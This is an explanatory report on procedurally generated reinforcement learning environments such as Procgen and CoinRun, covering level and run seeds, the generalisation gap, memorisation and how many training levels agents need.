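# Procedurally generated training environments and generalisation in reinforcement learning

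## What is a procedurally generated environment, and what counts as generalising from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For much of the field's history, researchers trained a program on one environment, such as a video game, and then tested it on the same one. A high score is then hard to interpret, because the program may have learned to play the game or may only have learned one long sequence of moves that works in it. The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a second program builds game levels from random numbers. Researchers can then make as many levels as they want, train on some and test on others.

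Researchers call the learning program the agent. In the maze game from Procgen, OpenAI's suite of sixteen procedurally generated games, the agent controls a mouse looking for cheese. At each time step the agent receives an observation (a colour image of 64×64 pixels), chooses an action (a move up, down, left or right) and gets a numerical reward (10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise). An episode is one attempt, from the start of a level until the mouse finds the cheese or time runs out. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability, based on what the agent has observed so far. In modern work, a neural network computes these probabilities.

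The return is the total reward in an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) set $\gamma$ to 0.999 for CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far end of each level, because a good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish. At that setting, a coin 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would keep less than 1%, giving the agent almost no incentive to reach it.

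Most results in this area come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and using that data to improve the policy. In each round, it removes any incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (typically 20%) from its value at the start of the round.

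### From a seed to a maze

A computer's "random" numbers come from a deterministic formula that starts from a value called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. A level generator uses these numbers to make every choice, so the level seed determines the whole level.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Procgen, generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, a 1956 method for connecting all the points of a network with links of the lowest total weight. The maze version starts with a grid in which walls separate all cells. It goes through the walls in random order instead of by weight, and removes a wall only if no path yet connects the cells on its two sides.

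Here is the procedure on a 3×3 grid with cells A, B, C in the top row, D, E, F in the middle and G, H, I at the bottom. There are twelve inner walls. Suppose the level seed puts them in this order:

| Wall between | Connected already? | Action | Group that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | no | remove | B, E |
| H and I | no | remove | H, I |
| A and B | no | remove | A, B, E |
| D and E | no | remove | A, B, D, E |
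| A and D | yes | keep | |
| C and F | no | remove | C, F |
| E and F | no | remove | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| B and C | yes | keep | |
| F and I | no | remove | all except G |
| E and H | yes | keep | |
| G and H | no | remove | all nine cells |
| D and G | yes | keep | |

The finished maze looks like this:

```
+---+---+---+
| A   B | C |
+---+   +   +
| D   E   F |
+---+---+   +
| G   H   I |
+---+---+---+
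```

Eight openings connect nine cells without any loop, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. A mouse at A with cheese at G must go right, down, right, down, left, left. If another level seed gives the same order but with the last two walls swapped, the generator removes the wall between D and G and keeps the one between G and H. The route becomes right, down, left, down, so the mouse must go left at E instead of right. An agent that had memorised the first route would end up at H, with a wall between it and the cheese.

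Nearly everyone counts levels by their seeds, with one small caveat: different seeds can produce the same layout. Procgen's mazes range uniformly in size from 3×3 to 25×25. A 3×3 grid allows only 192 different mazes (a 4×4 grid allows 100,352), so a thousand seeds at that size cannot give a thousand layouts. Some "unseen" layouts at the small end must therefore also occur in training.

The generator's algorithm also affects the layout of the levels. Kruskal's algorithm tends to produce mazes with many short dead ends, whereas a generator that extends one tunnel as far as it can before backtracking produces long corridors. Other Procgen games grow caves with cellular automata (grids in which each cell turns to rock or air depending on its neighbours) or place platforms one after another within jumping distance. Cobbe and colleagues believe that over 99% of the levels in each game are solvable,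 though nothing strictly guarantees it. Each Procgen level is deterministic once its seed is fixed. Even the enemies that seem to move at random in one game follow numbers derived from the level seed. The same actions therefore always lead to the same outcome, so an agent can do well on a level it has seen by memorising which actions work.

### Level seeds and run seeds

Training also uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, sample actions from the policy and order the data for the learning algorithm. The run seed fixes these numbers and adds no new levels. Papers often call both the run seed and the level seed "seed", so the reader has to work out which one they mean.

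*TANDEM* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, has an unusually clear protocol. It trains on about 12,000 levels, with seeds from 301 upwards, and tests on levels with seeds 201 to 300. Every method uses run seed 42, so the comparison covers many levels but only one training run per method. The paper therefore reports its comparisons as conditional on that one run seed.

Results from a few training runs can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the run seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016. If one group had been labelled a new method, the difference would have looked like a publishable improvement. More runs help, with diminishing returns. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement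 learning, the uncertainty interval narrowed on average from about 90% with two run seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, though, the first three runs agreed closely but the next seventeen gave different results.

The two kinds of seed can also vary together. For their main CoinRun curves, Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment five times, each with a new set of training levels, so the spread between runs reflects both the choice of levels and randomness in training. In another comparison in the same paper, they used the same 500 training levels in every run, so those error bars don't include variation from the choice of levels.

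### The seed as a context

To say precisely what an agent generalises over, one needs a mathematical object that contains all the levels at once. The standard description of a single environment is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an extension of it, the contextual Markov decision process, which they write as

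$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c)).$$

$S'$, $A$ and $O$ are the sets of possible states, actions and observations, $R$ is the reward function and $T$ is the transition rule. The new elements are $C$, the set of contexts, and $p(c)$, the probability of each context. A context $c$ is drawn from $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. It may affect the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and, through $\phi$, what the agent observes. Only the set of actions is the same in every context. In Procgen, each game is one such process, the context is the level seed, and fixing $c$ to a single value gives one level.

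The agent may or may not see the context. In Procgen, it sees an image of the level but not the seed that generated it. Seeing the seed would not help in a new level, because levels 4,011 and 4,012 are no more alike than any other two. A context such as a friction coefficient is different, because 0.6 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and a policy might interpolate. Contexts can also be richer than a single number. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates machine-learning research problems from a short configuration file, which has the same role as a seed.

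Procgen users choose the training levels with two parameters. According to the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, `start_level` sets the lowest seed and `num_levels` sets the number of levels, with a `num_levels` of 0 meaning no limit. Setting `start_level` to 0 and `num_levels` to 200 gives a training set of 200 levels.

### The generalisation gap

Write $G(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the level with context $c$. The mean return on $N$ training levels $c_1, \dots, c_N$ is

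$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\pi, c_i),$$

and the expected return over the whole distribution of levels is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[G(\pi, c)\right].$$

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, call these the empirical and the population risk, terms from statistics (a slightly odd choice, since here more is better). The generalisation gap is the difference:

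$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

A policy fixed before the levels were drawn would have a gap of zero on average. Training, however, searches for a policy that does well on these $N$ levels, and some of what it learns will apply only to them. Nobody can compute $J$ exactly over billions of seeds, so researchers estimate it from a sample of unseen levels. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the new levels, though an agent with memory may still adapt within an episode.

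In a hypothetical example from the maze game, without discounting, agent X finds the cheese in 190 of its 200 training levels and 600 of 1,000 unseen ones. Its mean returns are 9.5 and 6.0, a gap of 3.5. Agent Y finds the cheese in 140 of the 200 training levels and 650 of the 1,000 unseen ones, so its mean returns are 7.0 and 6.5, a gap of 0.5. Y does worse than X in training but better on unseen levels. An agent that moves at random might score 2.0 on both sets and have no gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore advise judging methods first by their return on test levels and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties or when it matters a great deal that performance in use does not fall far below performance in training.

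The size of the test sample also matters. With 1,000 unseen levels, the standard error of X's test score is about 0.15. With 32 levels it would be nearly 0.9, too large to detect the difference between X and Y. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of agents in the grid-world suite XLand-MiniGrid, measured this kind of error by re-evaluating trained networks on 32 maps. Across run seeds, two evaluations of the same weights correlated at only 0.81 for networks with memory and 0.70 for networks without. In the networks without memory, evaluation noise made up 37% of the apparent variation between run seeds. Cobbe and colleagues averaged over 10,000 episodes for each point on their CoinRun curves, which makes this source of error small.

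### New seeds or a new generator

So far, the test levels have come from the same generator as the training levels, with the same settings. This is an in-distribution test. In an out-of-distribution test, the generator or its settings change. For example, an agent trained on mazes of up to 15×15 cells might be tested on 25×25 mazes, or on mazes with longer corridors. Or the cheese might be in the top right corner of every training maze but somewhere else in the test. If the agent still runs expertly to the empty corner, that is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill on new levels but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

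Cobbe and colleagues use the term "axes of variation" for the features that differ between generated levels. In Procgen, these include the layout, the background, the appearance of objects, and where and when enemies appear. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 42 varied the starting state (which covers layout), 29 varied appearance, 20 varied the reward, and only 19 varied the dynamics, meaning the physics or rules. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since rearranging objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

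When environments vary along two or more axes, "outside the training distribution" includes cases of very different difficulty. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has only seen separately. A test with friction at 0.2 uses a value the agent has never seen, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle that.

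Such tests require access to the generator's settings. A seed alone doesn't provide this, because changing it changes every axis at once. Kirk and colleagues therefore criticise purely seed-based benchmarks, in which the experimenter can vary the number of training levels and little else. They recommend environments that let the experimenter control the important axes and leave some details to the seed. The criticism seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know why an agent fails as well as how often.

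Robotics researchers also use random variation, because they often train in simulation and no simulation matches the real robot exactly. They vary friction, masses, colours or lighting at random during training, hoping that the real values fall within the range. This is called domain randomisation. In its basic form, it draws training contexts at random from a fixed distribution, and Kirk and colleagues note that procedural generation can count as a form of domain randomisation. Learning becomes slower and harder as the variation grows, and the method covers only the properties that someone thought to vary. If a property is the same in every level the generator can produce, it is also the same in every in-distribution test, so an agent can come to depend on it without affecting the measured gap between training and test performance.

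## What do agents learn when the training levels never change?

Suppose an agent trains only on the 3×3 maze worked through earlier. The level is deterministic, so the agent sees the same six pictures whenever it follows the route to the cheese, and it needs the right action for each. A neural network can store these six picture-action pairs without representing walls or cheese. Its output for any other picture doesn't affect the final return.

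Another agent might have learned to find the open route in any maze, but it would take the same six steps and earn the same reward. Training return depends only on what a policy does in the situations it meets in the training levels, so two policies that agree there have the same $J_{\text{train}}$, however much they differ elsewhere. The training curve also rises in both cases, because the agent picks the right action more often as it memorises pictures or learns a rule.

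Agents with the same training score can perform very differently on unseen levels. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained sixteen network architectures, most of them borrowed from image recognition, on 100 levels of CoinRun. Thirteen reached the maximum mean training return of 10.0, but their scores on unseen levels ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 (figures are rounded to the nearest 0.5).

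For years the standard benchmark in reinforcement learning was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. These games are close to deterministic, so an algorithm called Brute could search for a good fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note that Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. Neural network agents do look at the screen, so it was less obvious how much they memorise.

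### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with five objects. Two diamonds give +1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt give −1 each, and a key gives 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that doesn't reach the key within 200 steps loses 1. The best possible score is therefore 2.1 in every level. Each level was an empty 9×9 room, a 13×13 room with eight scattered blocks, or a 13×13 maze of tunnels. The agents learned with A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. An extra copy played only unseen levels and never contributed to the updates.

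The researchers then made a version with nothing general to learn. In the training levels, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability $p$. The level seed determined which signs were flipped, so a given level always had the same rewards. At $p = 0.5$, a diamond is as likely to be bad as good, so an agent can score well only by recognising the level and remembering which objects are good in it. The test levels kept their normal rewards.

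These are the scores in the empty room, averaged over the three agents with the best training scores out of twenty runs per setting:

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, unseen | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

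With normal rewards, the agents in every row scored perfectly on the training levels and between −0.1 and 2.1 on unseen levels. With random rewards, the agents memorised 1,000 levels almost perfectly, so a near-perfect score on 1,000 training levels is not by itself evidence that an agent has learned anything general.

At $p = 0.2$, most objects keep their usual value, so an agent can learn the usual values and accept some losses, or it can memorise the exceptions as well. Agents trained on 1,000 levels scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 on unseen levels, so they had evidently memorised most of the exceptions. Agents trained on 10,000 levels scored lower in training (1.6) but higher on unseen levels (1.5).

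The same study has evidence that networks with more room to memorise do not necessarily generalise worse. It compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, with fully connected networks, which have separate weights for each position. The fully connected networks were slightly better at memorising random rewards and worse on unseen normal levels (0.9 against 1.2 with 100 training levels). Much larger convolutional networks beat the fully connected ones at both, with 1.6 against 1.3 on 10,000 training levels with random rewards and 1.4 against 0.9 on unseen normal levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues suggest that how well the network suits the task matters more than its capacity to memorise. A diamond normally has the same value wherever it lies, and a convolutional network has a built-in tendency to treat it that way.

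### Random starts and sticky actions

Before separate test levels became common, researchers mostly guarded against memorisation by adding randomness to the game. With random starts, the agent begins each episode somewhere else. Experimenters can't easily place an Atari player wherever they like, so they let the game run for a while without input or take over partway through a recorded human game. With sticky actions, the game sometimes ignores the agent's latest choice $a_t$ and repeats the one before it. The action it executes is

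$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\zeta \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \zeta, \end{cases}$$

where $\zeta$ is typically 0.25. Both techniques expose Brute, because a fixed list of moves soon goes wrong once the game departs from the script.

Random starts and sticky actions did little to prevent memorisation in maze agents when Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues added them during training. In the empty room, random starts raised scores on unseen levels a little, but the agents still fitted random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions, alone or combined with random starts, gave similar results. In the room with blocks, the combination made it harder to memorise large numbers of random levels. In the tunnels, it made no significant difference to training scores, and the agents still overfitted seriously.

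The researchers also tested whether sticky actions and random starts could detect overfitting. They took agents trained without added randomness and evaluated them on the same levels with it. Many agents that did badly on unseen levels still scored well with sticky actions, random starts or both.

Individual episodes that the researchers picked as illustrations suggest why. An agent trained on just ten tunnel mazes wandered around its starting corner of an unseen maze until time ran out. On a training maze with sticky actions, it sometimes drifted a square off its route, but it corrected itself and collected everything it should. Its policy had always been slightly random, so it had probably seen the neighbouring squares in training. It even succeeded with $\zeta = 0.99$, when the game nearly always carries out the action the agent chose one step earlier instead of its current choice. In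 a corridor, the right move for one square is usually still a good move on the next.

A random start revealed this agent's overfitting. When it started from a different square in the same training maze, it spent all 200 steps stuck in a corner. The same test did not reveal overfitting in another agent, which had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards. That agent had learned to navigate from anywhere and had memorised which objects were good in each level, so it still collected the right ones from its new starting point. What it had memorised about the objects is useless in any other level.

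A perturbation reveals memorisation only if it takes the agent away from what it memorised, and experimenters rarely know in advance what that is. Testing on unseen levels avoids this problem, at least when they differ from the training levels in the relevant way. Cobbe and colleagues similarly object to sticky actions in Atari because the agents still encounter nearly identical states over and over.

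### Training seeds in continuous control

Agents that control simulated machines needed surprisingly few training levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. These are level seeds as this report uses the term, though they fix little more than the starting state, such as the position of a target.

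In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. With one training seed, the mean test return was −99.1. It rose to −74.4 with two seeds and −52.3 with five, then hardly changed (−49.8 with a hundred). In Reacher, where a two-link arm has to touch a target, agents trained on one seed did as well on new targets as agents trained on a hundred (−11.3 and −11.4). Agents trained on two seeds scored −27.2, which fits no trend, but each figure comes from only a few runs.

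A harder version of Thrower placed five boxes at random and gave the agent a number identifying the target. Even with 100 training seeds, the agent scored lower in testing than in training. With one seed, the test score rose slightly and then fell as the agent kept fitting its only training case, a decline that was not visible in the training curve.

Overfitting also depended on what the agent observed. In Cartpole, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The researchers saw no overfitting when the agent received four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), but clear overfitting when it received images. They also built a task in which an agent uncovers a picture of a handwritten digit through a small moving window and then names the digit. In this task, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training pictures.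 They attribute the difference to noise and misleading patterns, which are scarce in the standard simulators but plentiful in natural images.

They also tested random rewards by dividing the states into three regions and multiplying the reward in some of them by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the randomised rewards, but agents trained on 100 seeds could not, and learned the true reward instead unless every region was randomised. This resembles the maze result at $p = 0.2$, although Cartpole is a weak test because almost any policy that keeps the episode going also does well under the original reward.

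### Sonic and its 47 training levels

The maze and control tasks are simple by design. At about the same time, OpenAI turned to commercial games. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained that the field tended to "train on the test set", and built a benchmark from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, with 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. Most test levels share their objects and textures with some training level but have a different layout. An agent earns 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

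Each agent could practise on each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of play, and its score was its average over that practice. PPO scored 1,489 from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on all 47 training levels, so the earlier training helped. But Rainbow, a different learning algorithm, scored 2,749 from scratch. Four people, with two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level, averaged 7,438.

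Agents that could not practise on the test levels did worse. Their zero-shot score stopped improving much after the first few million steps of joint training, while the training score kept rising for far longer. After about 50 million steps, further gains in training no longer helped even the agents that could practise. By then, most of what the agent was learning applied only to the 47 training levels.

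Nichol and colleagues also tried JERK, a script that doesn't use the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when it gets stuck and increasingly replays the action sequences that have earned the most reward. To discourage such replay, the benchmark has its own form of sticky actions, which delays a quarter of actions by one frame. Despite this randomness, JERK scored 1,904, more than PPO trained from scratch.

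Eleven test levels is also a small number for comparing methods. Joint training raised PPO's score on one Green Hill level from 2,478 to 8,769, and this level accounts for about a third of the average improvement. On one Star Light level, it lowered the score from 2,134 to 1,445. Cobbe and colleagues later wrote that agents struggled to generalise from so few training levels and that progress was hard to measure, so they used generated levels for CoinRun.

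### Irrelevant features on the screen

Song and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and found that an agent trained on Sonic relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner. A player who runs through a level the same way each time reaches each obstacle at about the same time, so the timer can indicate when to jump. The agent reached the same training reward of 5,000 even when it could see only the scoreboard. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as Sonic moves forwards.

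When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle, the test reward of one network rose from 1,052 to 1,141 and that of another from 1,130 to 1,250, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The improvement is probably real, but it is small next to the training reward of 5,000, so most of the gap between training and test reward must have had other causes. The training and test rewards aren't strictly comparable, because test episodes started from various points in the levels.

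Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent relies on features of its observations that have nothing to do with how the environment works. They write the observation of a state $s$ in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s)),$$

where $f$ produces the features that mean the same in every level (the player, the monsters), $g_\theta$ produces those that depend on the level (the background), and $h$ combines them into one image.

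A linear version shows exactly why training cannot separate the two. Suppose the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$, and the agent sees the state twice, once as $W_c s$, encoded the same way in all levels, and once as $W_\theta s$, encoded differently in each. Both encodings preserve all the information, in the sense that $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. An agent that has trained only on level $\theta$ can take a share $\alpha$ of its answer from the first copy and the rest from the second:

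$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps.$$

The action is perfect for every $\alpha$. In a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is essentially noise. Only an agent with $\alpha = 1$ still acts correctly, and its training score is the same as every other agent's. In a simplified one-step version, gradient descent provably does not remove the level-specific part, so some generalisation gap must remain. In experiments with the full version, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

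They also tested pure memorisation by showing agents only the output of $g_\theta$. In one such test, a small convolutional network with about 600,000 parameters memorised 30 levels but not 50. A deeper network with 622,000 parameters memorised two levels but not five, and a larger version with 823,000 could not memorise even two. The less these three networks memorised, the better they generalised in CoinRun. In the mazes, by contrast, larger convolutional networks had memorised more, so parameter count is a poor guide to how much an agent will memorise.

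### A fixed sequence of levels

The Procgen paper has the most direct comparison between fixed and varied levels. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on all sixteen games with a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent advanced by completing levels until it failed and had to start again. This is roughly how Atari games work. In principle the sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level, even at the easy difficulty setting.

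In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their scores rose as they got further. Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on levels in random order, with everything else unchanged, and the scores collapsed. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution", and call the earlier gains an illusion of meaningful progress.

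The experiment doesn't show that the fixed order caused the poor generalisation. An agent that never gets past level 20 has trained on at most about 20 levels, and it has played the first few far more often than the rest. Agents trained on so few levels would probably generalise badly in any order. But an agent in an ordinary video game is in the same situation, and there reaching a new stage looks like evidence of general skill.

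### A re-test on Atari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduces HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, and tests agents on simplified versions of the games they trained on. The agents systematically fail on these versions, regardless of the learning algorithm, although people handle them easily. The paper attributes the failures to shortcut learning, in which an agent picks the right actions for the wrong reasons. In Pong, for example, agents learn to use the position of the opponent's paddle to return the ball.

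A changed game of Pong is an out-of-distribution test, so an agent could fail it without having memorised any particular sequence of screens. The opponent's paddle tracks the ball in every standard game, so only a changed game can reveal that the agent depends on the paddle.

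## How many different levels does an agent need?

The Sonic benchmark was limited to 47 training levels. With CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues could vary the number from a hundred to about four billion and plot the score on unseen levels against it. They did the same for two related games and later for the sixteen games of Procgen.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin, which is always at the far right. Pits, saws and pacing enemies lie in between, and touching one ends the episode without reward. Reaching the coin gives a fixed reward, and the episode times out after 1,000 steps. The agent sees images of the area around the player. A still image doesn't show the player's speed, so the researchers painted it into a corner as two small squares.

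The level generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a level generated from a new random seed in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and episodes averaged about 100 steps. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each one about 26,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 160 times. (Their blog post gives a range of "thousands to millions" of plays per level, which doesn't fit their own figures.) The agent with unlimited levels saw about two million, almost all of them once.

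They repeated the experiment with a small network of three convolutional layers, taken from early work on Atari, and a deeper one from a system called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
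| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks finish nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of unseen ones. The deeper network's gap between training and unseen levels shrinks from 33 percentage points to 19 with 500 levels, 7 with 2,000 and less than 1 with 8,000. The small network's gap is still 5 points at 8,000 levels, and it narrowed partly because the training score fell. The deeper network does slightly better on unseen levels with 2,000 training levels than the small one does with an unlimited supply, so the number of levels an agent needs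 depends on the agent as well as the game.

### RandomMazes and CoinRun-Platforms

The other two games require memory, so Cobbe and colleagues added a recurrent layer (an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next) to the deeper network. In RandomMazes, the agent looks for the goal in a maze between 3×3 and 25×25 in size but sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it. In the smallest mazes that patch covers everything, while in a large one the agent has to explore and remember where it has been. It has 500 steps per maze. These are the percentages of mazes solved after 256 million training steps, averaged over three runs:

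| Training levels | Training | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 2,000 | 93.6 | 74.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The gap drops below one point at 64,000 mazes, eight times as many levels as the same network (without memory) needed in CoinRun. The mazes look much simpler to a person than CoinRun, which has moving enemies and changing scenery, so visual complexity is a poor guide to how many levels an agent needs.

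CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins across a larger level. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to avoid moving monsters and sometimes retrace its steps. Because the game is much harder, Cobbe and colleagues trained for two billion steps. The mean returns over three runs were:

| Training levels | Training | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
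| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Cobbe and colleagues interpret these results as overfitting up to about 4,000 levels. That fits the gap between training and test scores, which has nearly closed at 6,400 levels. But the agent trained on 6,400 levels scores 11.4 on unseen levels, more than a quarter below the 15.9 scored by the agent trained on unlimited levels, so adding levels still improves performance after the gap has nearly closed.

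### Procgen's sixteen games

Results from three games might not hold elsewhere, so Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen with sixteen. Besides backgrounds and the appearance of objects, the level seed determines the following:

| Games | What else the level seed determines |
|---|---|
| Maze, Heist, Chaser | the maze, plus the places of locks and keys (Heist) or the enemies' starting positions (Chaser) |
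| CaveFlyer, Jumper | the shape of the caves or terrain, and where the obstacles are |
| CoinRun, Climber, Ninja | the sequence of platforms and the hazards on them |
| Dodgeball, Miner, FruitBot | rooms and enemies; boulders, diamonds and the exit; barriers, gates and fruit |
| StarPilot, BigFish, Plunder, Leaper | when (and in some games where) ships, fish, cars or logs appear, and in Leaper the number of lanes |
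| BossFight | the boss's health, the number of rounds, the order of its attacks and the meteors that give cover |

The games therefore differ in how much a new seed changes. In Jumper, it gives the player a new landscape to search, while in BigFish it gives the same open water with different fish.

Two protocols are standard for measuring generalisation. On the hard setting, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. On the easy setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Both test the agent on levels drawn from the full distribution. "Hard" and "easy" describe the distribution, and individual levels vary a lot within each. A run takes about 24 GPU-hours per game on hard and 3 on easy, so training once on all sixteen games takes about 384 GPU-hours on hard and 48 on easy. This difference in compute probably explains why so many later papers use the easy setting.

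Returns have different scales in different games. A perfect score in Maze is 10, while an excellent one in StarPilot is 35. To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues first rescale each return $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

$R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained with its observations masked out. For eleven games, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, which is easy to work out. For three others, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the best achievable return, and for StarPilot and FruitBot they used the score of a PPO agent trained for eight billion steps. In Maze on the hard setting, $R_{\min}$ is 4 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, so a return of 7 normalises to 0.5. The benchmark score is the mean of the sixteen normalised returns.

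The constants also help interpret raw scores. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 out of 10, so a blind agent gets the coin in half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. If roughly the same holds for the original CoinRun, a success rate of 67% on unseen levels is only a third of the way from blind play to perfect play.

A trained agent can score below zero on this scale. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of Heist, in which the player collects keys to reach a gem. After 8 million steps, the agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels and a random policy averaged 3.15 on the same levels, both below the blind agent's constant of 3.5. Keshari recommends measuring the random score alongside every reported gap, because the gap between a training score and a test score near chance is weak evidence about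 generalisation.

### Five hundred levels or ten thousand?

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, on the hard setting, with four runs for each training set size. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the suite, summarises their results with two different figures. It reports that agents in all sixteen games need 500 to 1,000 levels before they can generalise to new ones, and that closing the generalisation gap takes as many as 10,000.

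Both can be true, because they describe different points on one curve. At 500 to 1,000 levels, the score on unseen levels starts to improve noticeably but is still well below the training score. The two scores meet at the higher figure. The deeper network's results on CoinRun follow the same pattern. Its success rate on unseen levels rises from 67% with 100 training levels to 85% with 1,000, but its training score is still 13 points higher at that stage, and the gap doesn't fall below one point until 8,000 levels.

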